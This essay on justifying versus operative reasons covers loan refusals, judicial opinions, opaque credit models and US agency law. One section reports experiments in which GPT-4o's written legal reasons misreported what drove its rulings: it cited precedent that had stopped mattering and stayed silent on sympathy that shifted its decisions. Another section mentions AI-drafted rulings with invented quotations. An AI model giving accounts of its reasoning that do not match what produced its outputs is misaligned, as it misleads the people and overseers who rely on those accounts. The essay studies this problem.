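# Justifying Reasons and Causal Explanations in Accountable Decision-Making

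## Reasons that justify a decision and reasons that produced it

People who make decisions about others often have to explain them afterwards. A judge writes an opinion, and a bank tells a customer why it won't lend. In explaining a decision, they may be reporting what led to it or showing that it was a good one. The same facts usually serve both purposes, so the difference is easy to miss. When the facts that led to a decision differ from those that justify it, it is unclear which accountability requires. This question is old in philosophy and law, but it has become more pressing since lenders and courts began to rely on computer models whose workings people cannot follow.

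In an invented case, a loan officer at a small bank recognises the name on an application. Years ago the applicant reported him to the council over a garden wall, and the officer has disliked him ever since. He refuses the loan. The refusal letter gives the reason as "debts too high relative to income". The applicant's existing debts do take up 52% of his income, and the bank's written policy is to refuse anyone above 45%. The officer saw that figure, but he didn't refuse the loan because of it. He had approved three other people with similar debts that month, and he would have refused this man even with a spotless file.

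The letter is accurate about the applicant's debts, and they are a sound reason for refusal. If citing them is enough to account for the decision, an officer can turn down anyone he dislikes, as long as he finds a suitable reason in the file. If it isn't enough, it is hard to say what the applicant has lost, because an impartial officer following the policy would also have refused the application.

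### Kinds of reason

The question "why?" can have several meanings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes. A normative reason, also called a justifying reason, is one that favours an action. T. M. Scanlon (1998) describes it as "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in some way. Such a reason exists whether or not anyone acts on it. For example, the 52% favours refusal even if nobody at the bank reads the file.

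A motivating reason is the consideration a person acted on, whether good or bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it. But a corrupt minister may introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which is not a reason for a minister to tax anything. The reduction in obesity still justifies the tax, even though it did not motivate her. Jonathan Dancy, in a book from 2000, warns against treating these as two kinds of reason. In a passage quoted in an earlier version of the encyclopedia's *Reasons for Action*, he says that we use a single notion of a reason to answer two questions, whether a consideration is a good reason and whether it is the one that moved the person.

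Explanatory reasons need their own category because people act on false beliefs. Othello kills Desdemona for her infidelity, which never happened. Something that never happened can't easily explain a killing, but the fact that Othello believed in it can. His jealousy also helps explain the killing, although it isn't a consideration he weighed. Similarly, the loan officer's motivating reason is, strictly speaking, something like "this is the man who reported me", and his dislike is part of the explanation. A full causal explanation, meaning an account of whatever brought the decision about, could also include things that are nobody's reason, such as a bad night's sleep.

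The earlier version of the entry lists "the agent's operative reason" as another synonym for a motivating reason. The term is also useful for institutions and machines if we broaden it slightly to mean the consideration or factor that actually produced a decision.

### Having a reason and acting on it

The officer might object that the distinction is too fine. He had the justifying reason, knew about it, and took the action it justified, so why wasn't it his reason for acting?

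The classic answer comes from a 1963 essay by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). At the time, many philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work held that citing someone's reason explains an action by fitting it into a pattern that makes sense of it, and that causes play no part in the explanation. Davidson accepts much of this view. Anyone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind (a want, a sense of duty, even a whim) and believes that this action is of that kind. Davidson calls this attitude and belief together the "primary reason", which shows what counted in favour of the action from the agent's point of view.

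But a desire and a matching belief aren't enough to explain an action, since "a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action", and still not have done it for that reason. Davidson's example is a man who exercises, wants to lose weight and thinks exercise will achieve this. All of that could be true of someone who goes to the gym only to see a friend. Davidson proposes that when someone does act for a reason, the primary reason caused the action. This is an inference to the best explanation. It shows that rival accounts had left out the connection between the reason and the action, but it doesn't prove that only causation could provide it.

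The essay also points out that we can know a rock broke a window without knowing a law about rocks and panes. In the same way, we can know that the loan officer's grudge caused the refusal without knowing a law of psychology. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Davidson imagines someone who is poisoning Charles and wants both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner may be mistaken about which motive caused the act. A sincere loan officer could make the same mistake, so an honest account of a decision may still be incorrect.

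Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes mostly keep the distinction but draw it in other ways. Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, finds two linked ways in Wittgenstein. The reason someone acted on is the one that weighed most in their deliberation, or the one that makes best sense of everything they said and did. Wittgenstein once imagined a student, James Taylor, stretching out an arm beside a river and knocking him in. To decide whether Taylor was pointing at something or subconsciously hated Wittgenstein, we would check whether there was a church steeple in view, whether Taylor had ever been unfriendly, and whether he usually told the truth, none of which involves looking for a mechanism.

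Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, adds two more candidates. For Elizabeth Anscombe, the reason someone acts on is the one they know as theirs without observing themselves. For Georg Henrik von Wright, it is the one that agrees with the agent's self-understanding and best fits their character and biography. Kietzmann accepts that the causal view is still dominant. Some of its defenders, however, no longer rely on Davidson's argument. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, grants that several anti-causalists have met the challenge, and instead defends the causal view on the ground that people often do what they have reason to do, which would be an odd coincidence if their reasons played no causal part.

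Which side wins this dispute matters less for accountability than one might expect. A causalist says the grudge was the officer's reason because it caused the decision. A Wittgensteinian can say the same on the basis of the three approved applications and the history with the garden wall. On both views there is a fact about which reason was the officer's, and the letter gives the wrong one. Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, reads Davidson's challenge as a demand that explanations by reasons be capable of truth and be more than rationalizations, and that demand applies on both views.

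The difference between how a decision was reached and how it can be justified also applies to machines. According to Queloz, Wittgenstein allowed that giving a reason can mean describing a route that leads to the action by accepted rules, even if the person never took it. Legal theorists similarly distinguish how a judge reached a ruling from how the opinion supports it. Wittgenstein also gave people's own statements of their reasons a special authority, though one that can be overridden. That makes sense for a loan officer, whose statement can fit with the rest of their life and character. A credit-scoring program has no such life, so there is only what caused its output and how it treats other applicants.

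### Explaining and justifying to a forum

Writers on the accountability of algorithms mostly use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka, 2021) describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be one person, an organisation or the general public, so the loan officer may have several: his manager, a regulator, and perhaps the applicant, if the bank has an effective complaints process.

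Bovens lists "explain" and "justify" on a single line, but they are separate demands because an actor can meet either without the other. An officer who cites the debt ratio justifies the refusal without explaining why he made it. Admitting to the grudge would explain the refusal but not justify it. Bovens's account of the questioning stage also suggests this distinction, since the forum may challenge the adequacy of the information it gets or the legitimacy of the conduct.

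An explanation can also help excuse someone for a decision that can't be justified. Suppose the officer had misread a debt ratio of 25% as 52%. The refusal would be wrong, but explaining the mistake would partly excuse him. The philosopher J. L. Austin insisted on this distinction between justifying an act, by arguing that it was right, and excusing it, by admitting that it was wrong but pleading ignorance or mistake.

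Not every definition separates the two demands. Kacianka also quotes the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, who lets a principal require an agent to "explain/justify" decisions. With the slash, it is unclear whether one can replace the other. The officer may therefore have met Lindberg's requirement once he has posted the letter, though he would still owe something under Bovens's definition, which joins the two demands with "and".

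Bovens's wording does not settle what makes an explanation good enough. Research on AI offers a helpful distinction between faithful explanations, which correctly describe what produced an output, and plausible ones, which people find convincing. The officer's letter is highly plausible but unfaithful as an explanation of the refusal. It is also a pretext, because he offers it to hide the real reason. If a colleague who knew nothing about the garden wall had used the file to write the applicant the same letter the next day, it would be only a post-hoc rationale, which is a statement of reasons composed after the decision that may or may not match what produced it.

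### Three positions

*Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (Lazar, 2022) gives grounds for the strictest view, that an account must cite the operative reasons. Lazar wants the powerful to make the right decision for the right reasons, and thinks fair procedure should protect people even from decisions that are justified only by accident. If nobody knows how decisions are made, the people subject to them must allow for a substantial chance that the process is unreliable. The officer's refusal was correct by luck, and the next person he dislikes may have no debts at all. Lazar's real example is Robodebt, an automated system that sent debt notices to Australian welfare recipients. A class action revealed that the system used an income-averaging rule, which Lazar argues it should not have applied. Nobody could have discovered this from a notice that only stated a believable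 sum.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, defend the opposite view, that justifying reasons suffice. They argue that a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation, is what matters to people subject to automated decisions, including loan decisions. They draw on the philosophers' distinction, using the example of a man who gives blood because he wants to find out whether he has an infection and can't be bothered to see his doctor. His motive explains the donation, but to judge whether he ought to have donated, we need to look beyond it to the risk to other people. By the same reasoning, a manager can check the refused loan against the bank's policy without any theory of the officer's mind.

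The officer can still be held to account on this view, because Babic and colleagues also allow the demand for justification to cover the process and the whole distribution of outcomes. A manager who pulls the month's files will find three people with similar debts who got their money. Treating similar cases differently needs its own justification, and there is none here. The position is weaker when a grudge affects only one decision and there are no comparable files.

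Or there may be no general answer, because people want accounts for different purposes. Lazar's paper also supports this view, arguing that what counts as an adequate explanation depends on why explanations matter and to whom the powerful owe them. The manager has to decide whether to keep the officer on, and for that decision the grudge is nearly all that matters. The debt ratio is enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether the bank is lending prudently. The applicant's case is harder. The letter suggests that he should pay down his debts and apply again, which is good advice unless the same officer reviews the new application.

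### Why opaque models sharpen the question

People can at least question a human officer. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a customer, Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550 out of a possible 1,000. The bank tries to be open by showing her the network, which has ten layers of 128 simple units with about 150,000 weighted connections between them, and the list of some 100,000 numbers that describes her. Lucie wants to know whether what counted against her was her income, late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can point to where her income sits in the list, but it can't tell her how it affected her score. A printout of the whole calculation would show accurately how the network produced the score, but it wouldn't convince anyone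 that the score was right.

SmartCredit is an opaque model, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Lazar traces opacity to secrecy, complexity, and machine learning's ability to pick up patterns that even experts can't make sense of. A court could address the secrecy by ordering disclosure, but Lucie's bank has already disclosed everything, and she still doesn't understand the decision.

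The bank's programmers trained the network to match the scores that human assessors had given to millions of past customers. If some of those assessors marked people down out of dislike, and the people they disliked had something in common, the network may have learned to mark down anyone who shares it. Dislike would then be one cause of the bank's decision to refuse Lucie without being anybody's reason for it, and the bank's staff could truthfully deny that they refused her out of dislike.

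The choice between the three positions has consequences here that it didn't have for the loan officer, who could tell the truth. If an account must cite operative reasons, Lucie's bank cannot account for its decision, even if it wants to. If justifying reasons suffice, the bank only has to find a sound ground for refusal among the 100,000 numbers it has about her.

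## Judges' written opinions

If justifying reasons were enough, Lucie's bank could work much as courts already do. A judge decides a case and publishes a written opinion giving the reasons for the ruling. Lawyers then argue about whether those reasons are good, and hardly ever about whether they are what led the judge to the ruling. If this is acceptable for judges, who can send people to prison, it may also be acceptable for a bank with an opaque model.

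### Discovery and justification

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the "context of discovery" (how someone reached a conclusion) from the "context of justification" (what supports it). He had in mind the difference between how a person finds a theorem and how they present it in public. In a popular example, the chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists don't count the daydream as evidence for or against the ring. Reichenbach left discovery to psychologists and thought the theory of knowledge should deal only with justification.

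In "The Judgment Intuitive" (1929), Joseph Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas, wrote that he would go through all the material in a case, think it over, and then brood and wait for "the hunch". He worked out the legal reasoning afterwards, partly to justify the hunch to himself and partly to get it past his critics. He compared this, half in jest, to the method of Judge Bridlegoose in Rabelais, who studied the papers in each case carefully and then threw dice. But he thought good judges should rely on hunches like his, which followed a full reading of the file and years of courtroom experience.

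The legal realists, a group of mostly American lawyers who doubted that legal rules alone settle cases, treated the essay as an insider's account of how judges decide. Jerome Frank argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that judges mostly work backwards from a conclusion to premises that support it. On this view, a written opinion is a poor guide to why someone lost. Frank thought that to understand rulings we should study whatever produces judges' hunches, including their personalities.

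Richard Wasserstrom's *The Judicial Decision* (1961) accepts that judges may well decide by hunch but denies that this discredits their opinions. He imagines a scientist who writes a thousand chemical combinations on slips of paper, pulls one out of a hat, and announces that it immunises people against cancer. That is a ridiculous way to choose a vaccine, but it doesn't affect whether the vaccine works. Similarly, an opinion is the judge's case for a ruling, and readers should assess how well it justifies the ruling, however the judge reached it.

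A judge's opinion is less like a clinical trial than it seems. A trial can show that a vaccine works no matter who chose it or how, but a ruling can only be defended with more argument, and in a hard case a competent lawyer can write a respectable opinion for either side. The opinion then shows that the result was permissible, but not why one party won. That depends on whatever tipped the judge, which could be something no lawyer would defend.

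### What an appeal court reviews

Babic and colleagues draw an analogy between opaque models and trial judges. In US federal courts, appeal judges generally accept the trial court's findings of fact, including its view of whether a witness was believable, and look for legal errors. They review the reasons in the trial judge's opinion rather than the judge's motives, even if they suspect that a former prosecutor is too favourable to the police.

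Babic and colleagues also imagine a judge who has to decide whether "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act include wetlands. Whether wetlands generally connect to rivers is relevant to the answer, but the judge's own wish to protect wetlands makes the interpretation neither better nor worse. They argue that if we can assess a judge's decision without examining the judge's mind, we can do the same with a model. This is one step towards their larger proposal to justify models' decisions instead of explaining them.

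Legal practice supports them even more strongly than they suggest. Federal appeals courts can uphold a judgment on a ground the trial judge never mentioned, as long as the record supports it, although they are stricter with government agencies. In *Fayerweather v. Ritch* (1904), the Supreme Court held that courts should never overturn a judgment because of the judge's later testimony about what he had in mind. Juries in criminal trials usually give no reasons.

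Bribery is a problem for the analogy. Babic and colleagues accept in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, and treat this as an extreme exception. But a judge who takes money to rule for the side that deserved to win can write a flawless opinion, and we would still want the case heard again. In *Bracy v. Gramley* (1997), the Supreme Court considered a subtler form of corruption. William Bracy was on death row after a trial before Thomas Maloney, a Chicago judge who had taken bribes from other defendants. Bracy hadn't paid, and argued that Maloney was harsh on people who didn't pay to avoid suspicion that he favored those who did. The Court unanimously allowed Bracy to look for evidence that this had happened at his own trial. Maloney's stated reasons couldn't settle the issue, which was what had actually motivated him.

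Courts try to address ordinary bias before a trial starts. Federal judges must step aside if someone might reasonably question their impartiality, and courts commonly assign cases at random. Appeal judges can ignore a colleague's motives partly because these safeguards exist. The analogy therefore supports leaving a model's workings unexamined only if someone has screened the model for bias. For SmartCredit, that would mean checking whether it had learned the old assessors' dislikes, which a sound reason for refusing Lucie would not reveal.

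Judges also have a duty of candour. David Shapiro, in "In Defense of Judicial Candor" (1987), argued that constitutions, statutes and precedents hardly restrain judges who feel free to believe one thing about them and write another. A judge who knowingly decides a case out of sympathy and cites a precedent as cover offers a pretext. But candour doesn't guarantee accuracy. Scott Altman's "Beyond Candor" (1990) separates candour from introspection, and suggests that judges who don't examine their own motives too closely may follow the law better. So a candid judge can be as wrong about the operative reason as Davidson's poisoner. Bank staff who write reasons for a model's output differ from such a judge because they know that they don't know what produced the output, and to be candid they would have to tell the customer so.

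Another difference is that an appeal court's stated reasons bind later cases. If the court holds that a general can be guilty of aiding war crimes without having directed his help at them, lower courts must apply that rule to the next general. Frederick Schauer argued more broadly in "Giving Reasons" (1995) that anyone who gives a reason commits themselves, at least provisionally, to a rule that goes beyond the case in front of them. A hidden motive can't bind later cases because nobody can cite it. This is a good argument for caring about stated reasons even when they didn't produce the ruling. The argument doesn't carry over easily to models, because a paragraph that the bank writes about Lucie doesn't affect how SmartCredit scores the next applicant. The bank would have to check separately that the scores are consistent with the paragraph.

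A judge endorses the opinion, and writing it can change the result. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning they can't find an honest argument for the ruling they had in mind, and they rule the other way. When this check works, the stated reasons are among the causes of the decision even if the hunch came first, because the judge would have dropped the hunch without them. A model's output goes through no similar check unless people hold back the results they can't justify.

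### Experiments on judges

Researchers can test whether judges' opinions mention what influenced their decisions by giving different judges the same case with one detail changed. Spamann and Klöhn did this in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016) with 32 US federal judges (later papers count 31), who had 55 minutes to decide an appeal and explain their decision.

The case came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army, had supported Bosnian Serb forces who attacked Muslim civilians. The legal question was whether aiding and abetting war crimes requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes. It was the kind of hard case that poses a problem for Wasserstrom's argument. The tribunal's appeal judges overturned Perišić's conviction in 2013 because the prosecution hadn't proved specific direction,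 and in 2014 another panel ruled that the law doesn't require it.

For the experiment, the researchers replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants. Ante Horvat was a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković was a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Each judge also received one of two real precedents, one favouring conviction and the other, more weakly, acquittal. The defendant's later behaviour had no legal bearing on his guilt, and law professors predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more.

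The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 percentage points. According to a later count in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), none of the judges mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons, but 61% mentioned precedent. The paper's figures also imply that, among judges who had the precedent favouring conviction, all of those with Vuković's case upheld his conviction, compared with about 40% of those with Horvat's.

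This doesn't show that any particular opinion was false. Some judges would have upheld the conviction of either man, and the experiment can't identify those who wouldn't have. A real Vuković could read the opinion in his case and find no grounds for appeal. Sympathy's influence appears only when we compare many judges, much as the loan officer's grudge showed up in the three applications he had approved.

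The result is tentative because the sample is tiny and three judges reversed the conviction but wrote reasons that pointed towards upholding it, which may have been slips. Posner and Saran also question whether sympathy was irrelevant, since a judge might treat remorse as evidence of what the defendant had intended.

Later studies of sympathy have had mixed results. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, gave the case to 299 judges in seven countries. They found the sympathy effect again and could barely detect an effect of precedent, although the 299 include American judges from the original experiment. But when Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a more ordinary case about a car accident, sympathy made no detectable difference. *‘Ideology’ or ‘Situation Sense’?*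 is also more reassuring. The 253 sitting judges in that study were as divided as the public over issues like climate change and marijuana, but these divisions didn't affect how they interpreted statutes.

The case for doubting that opinions show what moved judges doesn't depend on sympathy. In the car accident case, judges had to choose between Kansas law, which then capped damages for things like pain and suffering at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which had no cap. The plaintiff had severe injuries, and the court had put these damages at $750,000. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports that 31% of the judges chose Kansas law, whereas 46% would have if all had followed the designated law. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges wanted her to receive full compensation, yet most opinions don't mention how much the cap would cost her. This interpretation was made after the fact,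 and they think one of the legal tests was loose enough to allow either choice. If so, judges may have had a good justification as well as a hidden motive.

In China, the factor missing from opinions was a legal one, precedent. The Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, apart from a small set of official "Guiding Cases". In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) gave 48 Chinese judges the war crimes appeal with one of three precedents. Of those who saw a precedent strongly favouring the defendant, 60% overturned the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those who saw the other two. The judges spent about three times as long reading the precedent as the statute, but only 29% mentioned the precedent in their reasons. An American lawyer would see nothing wrong with following a precedent. These judges probably left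 it out because of what a Chinese opinion is supposed to contain. The omission still harms the losing party, who can't easily argue that a judge misread an earlier case if the opinion never mentions it.

### The same case before a language model

In a paper first circulated in January 2025, Posner and Saran repeated the war crimes experiment with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. They ran it 25 times on each of the four combinations of defendant and precedent, asking each time for a decision and a paragraph of reasons. The model upheld convictions more often when the precedent favoured conviction, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. It cited precedent in 99% of its paragraphs and never mentioned sympathy. On this evidence, its stated reasons matched what affected its decisions better than the judges' reasons did.

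The model's stated reasons stopped matching what influenced its decisions when Posner and Saran changed the instructions. They told the model that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. It still didn't treat the two defendants differently, but precedent no longer affected its decisions, even though it cited precedent in 89% of its paragraphs. In another version, they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. Sympathy then had a significant effect, but in the opposite direction from its effect on the judges. The model agreed more often with the conviction of the likeable Horvat, and again didn't mention sympathy.

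They also asked the model to decide Horvat's case according to various legal philosophies. It upheld the conviction every time and changed only the style of argument. Its legal realist opinion, for example, discussed the realities of modern warfare and the need to hold people accountable. If the reasons can change this much while the decision stays the same, the reasons probably did not produce the decision.

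Learning this took repeated runs with the defendants and precedents swapped, because any single paragraph was plausible under all of these instructions. Models are easier to test this way than judges. We can't wipe a judge's memory and present the same appeal with a nastier defendant, but a developer can do that with a model as often as it likes, and can find out which factors matter without understanding the model's internal workings. This makes the analogy with appeal courts less persuasive, because one good reason for leaving a judge's mind alone is that we have no reliable way of examining it, and for a model we have at least a partial one.

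Newer models follow the law more strictly. In the car accident case, Posner and Saran found that GPT-5 chose the designated law in all 200 runs, while the human judges did so 52% of the time. They aren't sure that this makes it a better judge, because bending a rule to avoid an injustice may be part of a judge's job. But an AI that imitated human judges would respond to things like sympathy and then write opinions as if only the law had mattered. Posner and Saran find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting that from a machine, although their evidence suggests that human judges do it.

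### Opinions drafted by software

Courts have begun to use language models to help write judgments. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) describes a Dutch pilot that helps judges write verdicts in criminal cases. The European Convention on Human Rights gives litigants a right to a reasoned judgment, but Metikoš and van Domselaar found no case law on what this requires when a court uses AI. The EU's AI Act more specifically entitles people to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers systems that help judges research and interpret the facts or the law, but leaves open whether the explanation must be faithful or only plausible.

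A judge who decides a case and then asks a language model for the reasons is using Hutcheson's method but delegating its second half. Wasserstrom could assess the draft like any other opinion, and judges already sign opinions drafted by their law clerks. But a clerk can tell the judge that the cases don't support the ruling. A language model that can produce fluent reasons for almost any result may never give that warning, and the judge would then lose the check that came from trying to write an opinion and failing. If the model produces its draft before the judge has decided, the judge may also simply adopt its conclusion. The reasons that produced the decision would then be somewhere in the model, even though the judge signed the opinion.

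Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models aren't yet fit for judges to use, either to interpret legal texts or to decide cases and write the supporting opinions. In 2025 two American judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, each withdrew a ruling that contained serious errors, including invented quotations in Neals's case. They later told Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that an intern and a law clerk had used AI tools, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

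## Two US government decisions: the census question and the humanities grants

A court reviewing a US government agency's decision generally has to judge it by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. If those reasons are inadequate, the agency has to reconsider, even if a good reason was available all along. Appeal courts give trial judges more leeway and can uphold their rulings on grounds the judges never mentioned.

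### The Chenery rule

The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). In the late 1930s, the managers of a utility company bought some of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, was considering their plan to reorganise the company. The SEC refused to let them exchange these shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other shareholders. It reasoned that courts had long treated managers in this position as trustees who mustn't profit from such purchases, though it didn't accuse these managers of fraud.

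The Supreme Court found no such rule in the old cases. The SEC's lawyers also defended the order by citing the commission's experience of how managers can abuse a reorganisation. That might have been a good reason, but the commission hadn't relied on it, so the Court sent the case back.

Justice Felix Frankfurter explained why agencies differ from lower courts. An appeal court that corrects a trial judge's legal reasoning is doing its own job. But Congress had given the SEC, not the courts, the job of deciding which reorganisations were fair, and a court that upheld the order on a new policy ground would be making the SEC's choice for it. The SEC then ruled against the managers again, with a better argument that cited its experience, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947, four years after its first ruling.

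The Chenery rule requires a contemporaneous reason, meaning one that the agency gave when it acted, but not necessarily a sincere one. The loan officer's letter would pass, because he cited the debt ratio on the day he refused the loan and the ratio was a sound reason, even though he refused only because of his grudge. The rule also excludes sincere reasons given too late. If an official forgets to write down the real ground for a decision and honestly reports it in court a year later, the court can't uphold the decision on that ground.

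In 2020 the Supreme Court applied the rule to a cabinet secretary's own explanation. The Department of Homeland Security had ended DACA, a programme protecting people who came to the US illegally as children, on the ground that it was unlawful. Nine months later a new secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memo that added policy reasons. The Court refused to consider them. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the rule gives people some confidence that an agency's reasons aren't just convenient positions for a lawsuit. So courts use timing partly as evidence of sincerity, though it's weak evidence because an official can prepare a pretext before announcing a decision.

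### Why courts rarely question officials

Courts mostly refuse to ask officials what led them to a decision. In a long dispute over the fees that agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards, the agents' lawyers were allowed to question the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, about how he had reached his decision, including how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his staff. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court held that he should never have had to answer. Justice Frankfurter cited *Fayerweather v. Ritch*, which protects judges from similar questions, and thought administrators deserved the same respect.

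There are also practical reasons not to question officials about their reasoning. Cabinet secretaries could spend much of their time giving evidence, and their staff might stop giving frank advice. A decision that has passed through a dozen offices may not reflect any one person's reasoning. But in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court allowed such questioning, even of officials who have made formal findings, after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior".

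Under Chenery, courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it stated, but Morgan makes it hard to find out whether anyone at the agency believed those reasons.

### The census question

In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask households whether their members were US citizens. He said the Department of Justice had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau, part of Ross's department, had advised against the question. It expected the question to make households with noncitizens less likely to respond, and thought existing government records would provide better data more cheaply. An undercount would be serious because the census determines how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives.

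New York and others sued, and obtained documents that suggested a different order of events. Ross had started work on a citizenship question about a week after taking office in 2017, and nothing from that time linked it to voting rights. His staff then looked for an agency that would request the question, and tried the Department of Homeland Security and the office that runs the immigration courts without success. Ross eventually spoke to the Attorney General, and in December 2017 the Justice Department sent a request that Commerce staff had helped to shape. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss better ways to get the data, the Justice Department refused to meet. The Supreme Court blocked the plaintiffs from questioning Ross under oath.

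In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court split 5–4 in two ways. Roberts and the four other conservative justices held that the law allowed a citizenship question and that the evidence before Ross could reasonably support his choice. Roberts then joined the four liberal justices in ruling against Ross because his stated reason wasn't the real one. Roberts wrote that the voting rights explanation seemed "contrived", and that judges don't have to be more naive than ordinary citizens. The Court therefore sent the decision back, even though it had found that Ross could lawfully make it and had given an adequate reason for it.

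Roberts tried to keep the ruling narrow. He accepted that new officials arrive with policies they already want, and that a court can't reject a stated reason just because officials also had unstated ones. He objected to the mismatch between the only reason Ross gave and almost everything in the record. Roberts never said what the real reason was. A few weeks before the ruling, the challengers had produced files from Thomas Hofeller, a Republican strategist who had died in 2018. Hofeller had written that citizenship data could be used to draw electoral districts that favoured Republicans and non-Hispanic whites. The Court didn't rely on the files. The government was running out of time to print the census forms and gave up on the question in July 2019.

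Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two others, dissented on the pretext ruling. He wrote that the Court had never struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He said a suspicious judge could pin the facts to a corkboard and connect them with string to make a conspiracy, and he expected opponents of future policies to encourage this. Justice Samuel Alito thought that Congress had left the matter to the secretary and that the courts shouldn't have reviewed it. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the liberal justices, disagreed with the ruling that Ross's decision was reasonable on its stated ground, because he thought the question would make the count less accurate without providing better data.

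Thomas's objection is serious. If enforcing the Voting Rights Act was a good enough reason to ask the question, it isn't obvious what the public lost by being given that reason when it wasn't the real one. I think the best answer is in the Justice Department's refusal to meet the Census Bureau.

The Census Bureau was offering better citizenship data than the census question would produce. That was a strong reply to the stated aim of enforcing voting rights, but useless if the real aim was something else. People who took the stated reason seriously spent their effort arguing against a reason that made no difference to the decision. Roberts described Ross's explanation as "more of a distraction".

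### When an invented reason is enough

The census ruling applied the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. In challenges under the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment, US courts sometimes accept any reason that would justify the law or policy, and sometimes require the reason the government actually acted on.

Courts use rational-basis review for most distinctions that laws draw, such as those between types of business. Under this standard, any conceivable legitimate reason is enough to uphold a law. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The Court suspected that the law was often wasteful, but upheld it because legislators might have thought that prescriptions were needed often enough to justify it, without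 requiring anyone to show that a legislator did think so. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Court called it "entirely irrelevant" whether the imagined reason had actually motivated the legislature.

Courts are stricter when a government treats people differently because of their race or sex. This is called heightened scrutiny, and its most demanding form, strict scrutiny, applies to race. In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), the state defended its men-only military college as a way to offer students a variety of educational options. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the justification must be "genuine, not hypothesized or invented *post hoc* in response to litigation". The Court accepted that single-sex education can benefit some students, but found no sign that Virginia had kept women out to provide that variety.

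One reason for the difference is that a legislature with hundreds of members may have no shared motive. Courts also don't want to second-guess every business regulation, such as the rules for opticians. But governments have often hidden racial or sexual prejudice behind respectable reasons, and a court that accepted any conceivable reason would miss that prejudice, even though it is a large part of what is wrong with those decisions.

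The standard of review can decide a case. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), opponents of a ban on entry from several mostly Muslim countries pointed to President Trump's hostile statements about Muslims. Roberts, again writing for five justices, considered the statements but applied rational-basis review, and upheld the ban because national security could reasonably explain it. A year later, in the census case, he examined whether Ross's stated reason was the real one, even though it was adequate, and ruled against him.

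### Mixed motives

Officials often have both a good reason and a bad one for the same decision. The Supreme Court's approach to this comes from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). Fred Doyle, an untenured teacher in Ohio, had argued with cafeteria staff, made obscene gestures at two students, and called a radio station about the school's new dress code for teachers. When the school board decided not to renew his contract, it cited both the gestures and the call, which the Constitution protected.

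The Court set out the same-decision test. An employee must first show that protected speech was a motivating factor in the decision. The employer can still win by showing that it would have made the same decision without the speech. Without this defense, the Court reasoned, a teacher about to lose his job could protect himself by calling a radio station. The lower courts later found that the board would have let Doyle go anyway.

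The test is what this employer would have done, so showing that a reasonable employer could have made the same decision isn't enough. An impartial loan officer following the bank's policy would have refused the man with the garden wall, but the actual officer had approved three people with similar debts. Without the grudge, he would probably have approved this man too, so the officer would fail the test. An employer also can't rely on misconduct it discovered after firing someone. As the Court said in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), the employer "could not have been motivated by knowledge it did not have".

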